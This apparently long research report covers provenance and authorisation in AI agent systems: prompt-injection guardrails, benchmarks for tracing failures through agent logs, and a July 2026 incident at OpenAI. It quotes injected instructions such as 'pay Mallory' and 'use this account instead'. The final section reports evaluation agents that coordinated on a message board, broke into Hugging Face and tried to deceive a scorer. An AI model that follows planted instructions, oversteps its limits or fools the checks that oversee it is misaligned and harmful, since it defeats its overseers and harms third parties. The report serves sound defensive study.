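*Influence Is Not Authority*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but does not give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer because the agent needs it to pay Alice. But this does not authorise the tool's output to determine who gets the money, since the user chose Alice. If the output also contains an instruction to pay Mallory and the agent obeys, the tool's text has shaped the transfer in both cases, but only in the second has the agent paid someone the user did not choose.

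### Moving one value from the user to a tool

Tests of guardrails usually compare an attack with a harmless run. The outside text, the action and the permission may all differ, so a change in a guardrail's score could reflect any of them. Ahad and colleagues therefore built 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. In one version of each case, the user supplies a value that the action needs, and in another, a legitimate tool supplies the same value. The action, its intended effect and the user's permission stay the same. The 24 cases yield 96 conditions, but conditions from the same case are not independent, so the statistics use a sample size of 24.

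The score follows CausalArmor's formula. It is the support that the user's request gives to the action minus the support from the tool's text, as measured by ablation, and a lower score looks more like an attack. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each computed the scores. Moving the value from the user to the tool had these average effects:

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the user's support | −0.43 | −0.53 |
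| Change in the tool's support | +0.75 | +0.48 |
| Change in the score | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases that moved towards "attack" | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

A measure of influence should behave this way, since the needed value now came from the tool. But this becomes a problem when a guardrail uses the score to decide what to allow. With a cutoff of zero, the harmless move changed the decision in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, always from "allow" to "flag".

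The researchers then changed the permission instead, replacing the authorised action with a similar one that the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory. On average, the unauthorised action looked more like an attack than the authorised action that relied on a tool, so the score does contain some information about threats. But the harmless move shifted the score farther on average, by 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. It had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma.

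In these constructed cases, the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions and had the models score them, so no agent chose the actions itself. Because CausalArmor's code was unavailable, Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the published formula and checked that it performed broadly as reported. The original program might give different numbers, but the direction of the shift would probably be the same because it follows almost directly from what the formula measures.

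A smaller check on ordinary benchmark tasks suggests the pattern also occurs outside constructed cases. Among 29 sensitive actions in harmless runs, the user's request was the dominant influence 75% of the time when the user had supplied the needed value, and 17% of the time when the agent had to look it up. With so few actions, the size of that gap is very uncertain.

### What happened when guardrails used the signal

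Adjusting the cutoff did not solve the problem. A cutoff that left every harmless action alone missed 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

AgentWatcher, another guardrail, has a model apply written rules to the most influential text. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 authorised actions and all 24 unauthorised ones. A user who wanted to pay Alice could therefore have the transfer flagged because somebody else had written "pay Mallory". It may be sensible to treat conflict as a danger sign, but a flag raised for that reason doesn't show whether the user authorised the transfer.

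AttriGuard, which checks whether a call reappears after it weakens the outside text, had a different problem. Ahad and colleagues tested it on 240 authorised and 240 unauthorised calls, counting repeats:

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the replay produced the same call | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the later review by a model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked in that review | 112 (66%) | 86 (85%) |
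| Blocked overall | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

The review was stricter with unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it. More than half matched a call in the replay and passed automatically. Ahad and colleagues could not establish whether the conflicting instruction had survived the weakening and caused those matches. The overall difference in blocking could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 36 percentage points fewer unauthorised calls blocked to 15 points more.

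AttriGuard did better when agents could continue after a block. The researchers chose 14 ordinary tasks and ran each one with clean, agreeing and conflicting outside text, with and without AttriGuard, five times per combination. They had predicted that AttriGuard would prevent more authorised outcomes under conflicting text than under agreeing text, but found the opposite. With conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome fell from 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) to 2 (2.9%). The authorised outcome rose from 38 runs to 47, though this could be due to chance.

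AttriGuard may still have prevented some authorised outcomes when nothing was wrong. The number of runs with the authorised outcome fell from 60 to 52 with agreeing text, and from 41 to 35 with clean text.

The live runs help explain how a guardrail can make mistakes about single calls and still protect users. After AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals under conflicting text, the agent then did what the user had authorised in 12 of those runs. But when AttriGuard blocked nine authorised proposals, the agent never achieved the authorised outcome. The experiment used one fixed conflicting instruction, so it does not show how AttriGuard would perform against an attacker who adapts.

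Task success is not a reliable sign of permission either. In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark counted the task as a success even though the agent had not achieved the outcome the user authorised.

### When every detail comes from retrieved text

In the transfer to Alice, the user at least named the recipient. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark tasks in which the user leaves every sensitive detail to a file. A typical request is to read "payments.txt" and pay the bill. The account number, amount and reference come from a file that an attacker might have edited, so a legitimate payment and a hijacked one take their details from the same sources.

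Agent-Sentry, the guardrail in that paper, learns which sources normally supply each argument of a tool call. It allowed 96% of harmless runs on tasks like those it had learned from, where users usually supplied at least one sensitive detail. The same version allowed only 64% on benchmarks where all such details came from files and messages. Unfamiliar sequences of tools also contributed to the drop.

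Sequeira and colleagues argue that a realistic user would give at least one detail, such as the recipient's account number. Some users would, but others ask an assistant to pay a bill so that they don't have to copy out the account number.

Checking the value itself does not help much. In Agent-Sentry's tests, one email address was the correct recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others, so a list of approved addresses would either let the attack through or block legitimate emails. For such unclear cases, Agent-Sentry uses a language model to compare the action with the user's request and to check whether the value came from ordinary content or from a passage giving orders. The model should reject an invoice that ends with "use this account instead", but it could accept a fake invoice that looked just like a real one.

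### Who sets the items on a to-do list

AttriGuard excludes requests such as "complete the to-do list in this file". He and colleagues point out that an attacker who can edit the file could make the agent do anything by adding items, without any manipulative language.

AttriGuard distinguishes this from partial delegation. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page legitimately determines which of the two gets the email, but the user has not authorised it to choose Carol. AttriGuard does cover attacks that try to add Carol.

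The exclusion follows from how AttriGuard defines a suspicious call. A call counts as driven by outside text if it needs more influence from that text than the user's task warrants. What the task warrants depends on what the user permitted, which a replay can't establish. If the user has approved whatever is on the list, the definition can't distinguish an item the user wanted from one that somebody planted. He and colleagues removed few cases for this reason. Together with attacks that produce only text, such cases made up 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attacks. These counts reflect the benchmark's contents and don't show how often people make such requests.

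For example, a file might contain three items. The user wrote "book a room for Thursday", a colleague added "send Bob the sales summary", and a stranger with access to the file added "pay this invoice". An orchestrator reads the file and starts one subagent for each item.

Call ancestry traces all three subagents to the orchestrator. Derivation traces each subagent's brief to a different line of the file, and the file's edit history, if it has one, might identify the three writers. Each task depends on both its line and the user's request, so deleting a line would remove only that task, while deleting the request would remove all three. If the user authorised the whole list, the authority for every task comes from the user.

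The stranger wrote the invoice item, the user's request led the agent to act on it, and the orchestrator started the subagent that paid it. Naming only one of them as "the origin" would leave out something an investigator needs. It is still unclear whether the user meant to approve items that other people had added. A manager who invites colleagues to add requests probably did, while someone who believed the file was private did not, but both would type the same sentence and the agents would behave the same way.

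In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) describe a system called AuthGraph. If a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in an email, AuthGraph treats the email as trusted, but only for a limited set of tools. The paper classes any harm from a tampered email as a consequence of the user's decision to trust it, not as a breach of permission. This may be a workable way to assign responsibility, but it does not establish what the user meant to approve.

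The limit on tools provides some protection. If the permitted tools excluded payments, AuthGraph would block the stranger's invoice. But a model chooses those tools based on the user's request and the catalogue of available tools, before it reads the file. For "complete the to-do list", it has to predict what kinds of task the list contains. Predicting too narrowly would block items the user wanted, but a prediction broad enough to include payments would let the invoice through.

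### Recording influence and permission separately

AuthGraph is more useful when the request is specific, because it builds one graph of where each value came from and another of where it was allowed to come from. In its main example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. The permission graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search, but the agent tries to book with a false code that an attacker planted in a hotel listing. A check on tools alone would allow the booking, since the agent has permission to book flights. AuthGraph blocks it because the code came from the hotel listing.

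The same method would handle the transfer to Alice by requiring the recipient to come from the user and the account number to come from the bank's lookup tool. Alice's account number would pass even though it came from outside the request, but Mallory's name would fail because the user didn't supply it.

On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79% to 76%. Without its check on where values came from, 18% of attacks succeeded. AuthGraph cannot detect a false code if an attacker has corrupted the flight search itself. Wang, Li and Tian designed it for single agents.

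That last limit matters for subagents. A brief to "pay account 4471" contains the account number, but not the fact that the user chose Alice and left only the number to a tool. A tracing tool would therefore have to record the following for each value in a brief, and keep it with the value when one agent hands work to another:

- the text it came from, including the version of the file and, if known, who wrote the line
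- any evidence that this text influenced the value, marked as a test result or a guess
- who had the right to set the value, and which sources they allowed for it
- whether somebody stated that permission or a program inferred it

The first two items concern influence, and the last two concern permission. A delegation identifier shows which grant an action used but not who could choose each value, so it is only part of the permission record. Surapani and colleagues call authority *implicit* when a system infers it from an instruction or a session, and *explicit* when there is a concrete record of it, such as a token. They recommend explicit delegation with limits on the permitted actions and their arguments, purpose and duration. For example, a user could approve payments from the to-do list only for items added before that morning.

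*AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that combines the two kinds of evidence. It checks where an action's authorisation came from and what it covers, and also where the material in the action came from. Its trusted starting points are the operator's declarations and the events issued by the surrounding software. But in tests, checks that traced content worked less well when agents rewrote values or legitimately reused content. An orchestrator that writes a brief in its own words is likely to do both.

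### Whether a vague request contains permission

AuthGraph's permission graph is a model's interpretation of the user's request. An attacker cannot influence it through a web page or an email, because the model receives neither when it builds the graph, but the interpretation can still be wrong. If the user says "pay the bill" and there are several invoices, there may be no correct interpretation. Agent-Sentry excludes such prompts from its scope.

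*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tests how well agents infer what a user has permitted. In one experiment, an agent read an email whose sender said that an automatic reply would be fine. Some users had asked the agent to reply to their emails, while others had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B replied in about 97% of cases when the user had asked it to, but also in about half the cases when the user had asked only for a summary. A version of the model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying in 85% of those summary-only cases.

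Past requests helped agents work out the limits of their permission. In another experiment, a user gave an agent permission for one kind of action without saying what it excluded, and a colleague then asked for something else. With no past requests to look at, three commercial models carried out the colleague's request in 30% to 36% of cases. After seeing one to ten legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 each did so in about 24%.

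Stating the limit also helped. When a colleague's message combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised email to an outside contact, GPT-5.4 sent the email in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

Better models could reduce these errors, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that some are unavoidable. Suppose two situations look identical to an agent, but the user would approve an action in only one of them. The agent must act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore wrongly holds back with probability 1 − *p* in the situation where the user would approve, and wrongly acts with probability *p* in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one error increases the other.

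The proof does not show how often such pairs occur. The agent could tell them apart with extra evidence, for instance by asking the user or verifying who sent a message. Without such evidence, an investigator reading the log afterwards has the same problem as the agent and cannot determine whether permission was given.

Many requests are clear enough on the points that matter. "Send money to Alice" rules out paying Mallory, even if it leaves the account number open, so a tracing tool can mark a payment to Mallory as unauthorised. "Complete the to-do list" does not settle whether the user authorised paying the stranger's invoice. Unless the user has set a limit elsewhere, the tool should mark permission for that payment as unclear until someone asks the user.

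## How accurately causes are traced through agent logs

A tracing tool can leave unclear cases open, but it has to get the clear ones right. The nearest task on which researchers have measured accuracy is *failure attribution*, in which a person or program uses the log of a failed multi-agent run to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure.

### How tracing a failure differs from tracing a goal

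Both tasks start from something visible at the end of a run, such as a wrong answer or an unexpected recipient, and work back to where it entered. Most of the steps in between only pass it on. If an orchestrator mistakenly puts last year's revenue in a brief and three subagents repeat it, a good tracer identifies the orchestrator's step, not the repetitions.

A failure is easier to check, though, because test questions have known answers. Anyone can see whether a run failed, and an experimenter can in principle correct one step and see whether the run then succeeds. There is no such test for where a goal came from. In the sales example, the run would probably count as a success because the summary reached Alice, so a collection of failed runs would leave it out, even though the user never asked for Bob to get a copy.

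Failure attribution also gives a different kind of answer from goal tracing. It names an agent and a step, both of which are always in the log. If someone did treat the email to Bob as a failure, the attribution would probably point to the step where the orchestrator wrote the brief, rather than going back one more link to the document. If a name came from the model's weights, no step in the log would be its source. Accuracy at failure attribution is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy at goal tracing, and probably overestimates it.

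### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for the question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. Some of those logs have 130 steps.

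Three experts read the logs and labelled each with one responsible agent and one decisive step. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
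- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each figure is an average of two conditions, one in which the model also received the correct answer to the original question and one in which it did not.

| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, CaptainAgent | Step, Magentic-One |
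|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29 | 12 | 19 | 4 |
| All at once | 53 | 54 | 13 | 4 |
| Step by step | 31 | 34 | 20 | 8 |
| Binary search | 37 | 44 | 20 | 7 |

The paper's headline figures come from different methods, and no single method achieved both. On average, the all-at-once method identified the correct agent 53.5% of the time, and the step-by-step method identified the correct step 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, the best methods were barely better than random guessing at finding the correct step. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no correct steps.

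Near misses were more common. When the model read the whole log at once, it picked a step within five of the correct one in 43% of Magentic-One runs, which could save an engineer a lot of reading. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the Magentic-One logs. A company could therefore use individually unreliable attributions to learn which of its agents needs work. Averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know why one particular email went to Bob.

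### How much of the log a tracer needs to see

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the full text it read beforehand. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the programming system SWE-Agent. Its logs include the input to every step and metadata such as the system's code and each agent's instructions.

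They then hid parts of these logs from a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps:

| What the tracer could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Access to the full logs, including inputs, raised step accuracy by about three-quarters. The gain cannot come from easier marking, because the labels were the same in every row. This is strong evidence that developers should record inputs if they want to trace tasks. OpenTelemetry's conventions, however, leave message content off by default. Goal tracing would probably depend on inputs even more, because the source of a subagent's brief is often in the text the orchestrator read.

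The 66% and 30% figures also come from tests in which the tracer was given the correct answer to the original question. Without it, they fell to 59% and 26%. An investigator looking into a suspicious task does not have that answer, so the lower figures are the fairer comparison.

Chen and colleagues also let the tracer replay runs. It chose up to three candidate steps, altered the request at each one to prevent the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%. The replays stopped after three steps because random variation grows with length, so the test can show whether a correction improved those steps, but not whether it would have made the run succeed.

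Accuracy also depended on where the mistake was. In Magentic-One, the tracer found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Early mistakes, such as splitting up the job badly, may have no visible effect until much later. The low accuracy on early steps is a problem for tracing goals, since an orchestrator often writes its briefs early. The other two systems did not show this pattern, so it may reflect Magentic-One's long cycles of exploring and replanning.

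### Following information back through the run

An investigator who has only the agents' outputs can try to reconstruct what each agent used. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with a method called EMFA:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible.
2. A language model links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used.
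3. The program follows these links back from the failure, and the model marks where an error entered, where it changed and where an agent corrected it.
4. The model separately looks for loops in which agents kept trying the same thing without progress.
5. It picks up to four candidate steps and judges whether fixing each one would have saved the run.

On Who&When, using GPT-4o and no answer key, EMFA named the right agent in 74.1% of Magentic-One logs and 66.7% of CaptainAgent logs. It named the right step in 32.8% and 50.0% of them, respectively, or about 82 of the 184 logs in total. Its lead over the previous best method on Magentic-One was 3.45 percentage points, or two logs.

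Most of the step accuracy on the long logs came from following information back. When Liao and colleagues removed that part and kept the search for loops, step accuracy on Magentic-One fell from 33% to 2%. So a tracer can make up for some missing inputs by working out which step used which information, much like reconstructing derivation links for a brief.

EMFA's last stage is weaker than a replay because a model only predicts what would have happened after the fix. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter position in its title. Still, EMFA's approach suits Who&When, whose labels are also judgements, made by experts, about what a fix would have done.

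### Accuracy on unfamiliar systems

A tracer can also learn from labelled examples. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on 3,208 failed runs. On 790 other runs from the same collection, it identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy fell to 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps.

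The drop shows that a high score may be a poor guide to accuracy on a new system. The labels in TracerTraj, the training collection, came from an automatic process that included planting errors in runs, so a model trained on them may partly learn what planted errors look like. The systems and tasks also differed, and the test does not separate these explanations.

The small model's predictions were still useful to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When Jiang and colleagues added them to its prompt, its step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22% to 43%, or 80 correct steps in 184 logs. EMFA achieved about the same accuracy with a very different method.

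ASCon processes the steps before and after each action separately. Earlier steps help show whether the action was out of place, and later steps show what it led to. Processing both the same way lowered step accuracy by about five percentage points. A guardrail that approves or blocks a brief when the orchestrator writes it has only the earlier steps, so it may do worse than an investigator who reads the finished log.

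Most of these results come from GPT-4o, an older model, and stronger models might do better. But when Liao and colleagues tried EMFA with three newer open-weight models, it did worse with all of them, possibly because its prompts were developed with GPT-4o.

### What counts as the right answer

All these scores depend on labels, and the benchmarks define the decisive step differently. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. In Who&When, step *t* is decisive if

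Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

If an agent copies a wrong date from a web page and another agent uses it in a calculation, correcting either step might give the right answer. When several steps qualify in this way, only the earliest meets the formal definition.

The written instructions to the annotators were looser. If several agents had made mistakes, annotators were to choose the agent with the most serious one, which need not be the earliest. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. The instructions explicitly allowed some subjectivity.

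Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch it. Under Who&When's definition, the cause is the invention, since correcting it would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues choose the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. The same answer about the same log could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other. "Inevitable" is also hard to apply literally to language models, since almost any failed run might have succeeded if the model's outputs had been sampled again.

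The choice matters even more when tracing a goal. If a reviewing agent should have removed Bob from the brief and did not, the review was the last point at which the system could have stopped the email, but Bob's name came from an earlier step.

Experts also disagree about individual logs. The Who&When annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. Chen and colleagues measured agreement before discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. The paper also describes the logs as divided evenly among the three annotators, so it is unclear how many logs had more than one annotator.

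*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently review every step of 289 logs. They could mark any number of steps as failure-inducing and had to describe what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases. Some of this disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, an expert who expects the agents to search the web first would fault different steps than one who accepts writing code first.

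In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks mostly because the benchmarks used a single label, not because the models are weak. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views. They are probably right that some answers marked wrong were defensible. But ambiguous labels cannot explain why hiding the inputs cut step accuracy by more than a third in TraceElephant, where the labels stayed the same.

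A list of plausible answers is also less useful for tracing goals than for debugging. An engineer with three plausible fixes can try all three. If the tracer lists the user, the document and the model as plausible sources of Bob's name, the investigator still doesn't know which one it came from.

### Errors over several hand-offs

Tracing a goal often means getting several answers right in a row. Suppose a line in a document reaches a subagent after four hand-offs between agents, and a tracer gets each hand-off right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all four right is

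0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The table shows how quickly this falls with longer chains or a weaker tracer.

| Accuracy per hand-off | Two hand-offs | Four hand-offs | Eight hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |

To trace all four hand-offs correctly 90% of the time, the tracer would need to be about 97.4% accurate on each. The step accuracies from failure attribution cannot be used directly in this table, because finding one bad step among a hundred is a different task from matching a brief to one of five items in a context, and could be much harder.

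Errors are often not independent. Some runs have complete logs and plain wording, while others lack the inputs throughout, so a tracer tends to get whole runs right or wrong. If half of all runs are easy enough to trace perfectly and the tracer gets 80% of hand-offs right in the other half, its average is still 90%, but it gets all four hand-offs right in about 70% of runs. With an average of 90% at each hand-off, the share of runs traced without error could be anywhere from 60% (if no run contains more than one error) to 90% (if all the errors fall in the same runs).

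One mistake can also cause the next. If the tracer picks the wrong brief at the last hand-off, it will look for the source of that brief in the wrong agent's context. Rewording at one hand-off also affects later ones, because once an agent has replaced "Bob" with "the regional manager", every later brief lacks the distinctive name.

Multiplication still works in these cases if each figure is the tracer's accuracy when it got the previous hand-offs right. Researchers would have to measure this by starting the tracer from the correct brief each time. They would also have to score the final source separately, because a tracer can reach the right document by a wrong route. Such a result may be good enough for someone who wants to delete the document, but not for someone who wants to know which agents passed on its instruction.

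### The missing benchmark and the unprotected logs

Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found that none tests the complete provenance chain. They rated what each one tests, then applied a fixed rule to the ratings, so a reader can check the result entry by entry. The ratings are less certain, because no second person rated the entries independently. The researchers could also have missed a suitable benchmark, because they searched by following citations from fifteen starting works.

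Their finding that few systems report *tamper-evident* logs, which reveal later changes, is also limited, since some systems may protect their logs without mentioning it. But all the accuracy figures above assume that the log has not been falsified. A tracer that reads a false entry correctly will still give the wrong answer, and the July 2026 OpenAI incident involved falsified records.

### What a goal-tracing benchmark would need

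The sources have to be known before the run starts. An experimenter could plant a goal in a particular place, let the agents work, and ask a tracer where the resulting task came from. With the sales example, the test could include these kinds of run:

| Kind of run | What the experimenter sets up | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single source | Only one text, such as the request or a document, asks for Bob to get the summary | That text, for Bob's name |
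| Paraphrase | A document names Bob, and two agents reword the task before it reaches the sender | The original line in the document |
| Merged goals | The user names Alice, a document names Bob, and one brief covers both | A separate source for each name |
| Duplicated source | Two documents each ask for Bob | Both documents |
| No instruction | No text asks for a copy to compliance, but the model adds one | The model |

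Planting a line does not guarantee that it caused the task. The orchestrator might have ignored it and included Bob for another reason, so the experimenter would need to repeat each run without the line. If two documents duplicate the same source, the experimenter would need to remove each one separately and also both together.

A planted goal must also have no metadata or wording that marks it as planted. *BLADE* (2026), whose experiments cover natural and injected failures, removed metadata that revealed where the injected errors were. If planted goals always sounded like orders and always appeared in documents, a tracer could score well by naming any document that contained an order as the source. Putting the same sentence in the user's request in some runs and in a document in others would prevent this. Testing on systems that are new to the tracer would show whether its performance drops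 as ASCon's did.

Runs in which the source is not an instruction are the hardest to construct. A useful starting point is *Agentic AI Process Observability*, in which Fournier, Limonad and David ran a three-agent calculator 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. In some runs, an agent called a tool for evaluating parentheses although the expression contained none, because the model had added them. In most runs, the manager agent did arithmetic that its instructions told it to delegate.

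Fournier and colleagues then asked a language model to find an instruction behind one such variation, in which either the calculator or the manager did the addition after a division. The model found the rule about the order of operations, which explains why addition came next but not why the manager sometimes did it instead of the calculator. A tracer could make the same mistake with a brief by attributing a whole task to an instruction that explains only part of it.

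Repeating runs also helps detect rare habits. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a share *p* of runs, an experimenter needs *n* runs, where (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs requires 299. It would be quicker to train a copy of the model to add compliance to every email, so that the experimenter knows the habit is in the weights.

A tracer must also be able to answer "the model" or "cannot tell". The Who&When instructions required annotators to pick an agent, and a similar rule for goals would force the tracer to blame some text in every run. Wrong attributions could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10 briefs in 1,000 contain a goal from a planted document, and a tracer catches 9 of them but wrongly blames a document for 5% of the other 990. It would blame a document wrongly about 50 times and correctly 9 times. Reporting only overall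 accuracy would hide this, because that figure would still be about 95%.

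## Tasks with no parent call in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Tracing tools generally rely on a task passing down a chain of calls, from a user to an orchestrator to a subagent. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI took on tasks from other agents that had not called them. OpenAI had intended each one to work alone on a security evaluation, but they found a way to exchange messages, divided up work and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

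### The agents and the message board

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a *flag*. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The instructions told each agent to use only the flaw named in its task and warned that any other approach would fail.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

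Most of what is known about the board comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

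According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the company connected its agents with the attack.

### What a trace would show

Call ancestry correctly traces any agent on the board to the evaluation program that started it, but does not explain a task the agent picked up later. When one agent posts an assignment and another reads it, the post and the read are tool calls in separate traces, and no parent pointer links them. Neither trace has a gap, so an investigator looking for broken chains would not find one.

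A provenance graph can connect two tool calls through a message, which it records as an entity that one call generated and the other used. But agents often loaded many messages at once. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries on the board had reached 14 megabytes. Most tasks would therefore have too many ancestors for the graph to single out a source.

The assignments nevertheless formed chains. One agent posted hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this agent. It acted as an orchestrator, but it had started none of these agents and had no official authority over them.

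### How the investigators worked

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, the last ending on 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The transcripts included each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations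 from the agents' reasoning.

The investigators' first set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript from the relevant dates that mentioned the board's location. The investigators tested this larger set by drawing 100 messages at random and having a model look for the agent that wrote each one. The model found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. This is good evidence that few agents were missing, although the transcripts still lacked almost a tenth of the activity on the board.

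The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. In a test on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the order of two messages and make a reply look like the request.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read it, often with one instance directing many subagents. In one procedure, the model picked out the most important messages that an agent wrote and read in each stretch of its transcript. It also scored how much each message changed what the reader did. Matching writers with readers produced something close to a provenance graph, but the scores were only the model's guesses about causal influence.

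Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand, but they had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. They caught one instance of the model overlooking a large amount of data and another inventing differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had deliberately written a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose.

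They also could not replay any decision by the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident. So for about 95% of the agents involved, nobody could test a message's influence by removing it and replaying the decision.

Some questions remained open for other reasons. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped or how they would have used what they had learned. The scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

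### One task from the instruction to the agent

The attack at first depended on login details for Hugging Face. The task of finding them can be traced through the record, starting with the agent that founded the board and called itself PHASEONE10841. This agent had an ordinary ExploitGym task, decided that the flaw named in it could not give it the flag, and posted a request for ideas.

Other agents soon worked out how to produce flags without exploiting the software. They did not rely on these flags, because the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents therefore set out to understand this check and deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and an agent that submitted its flag would have passed.

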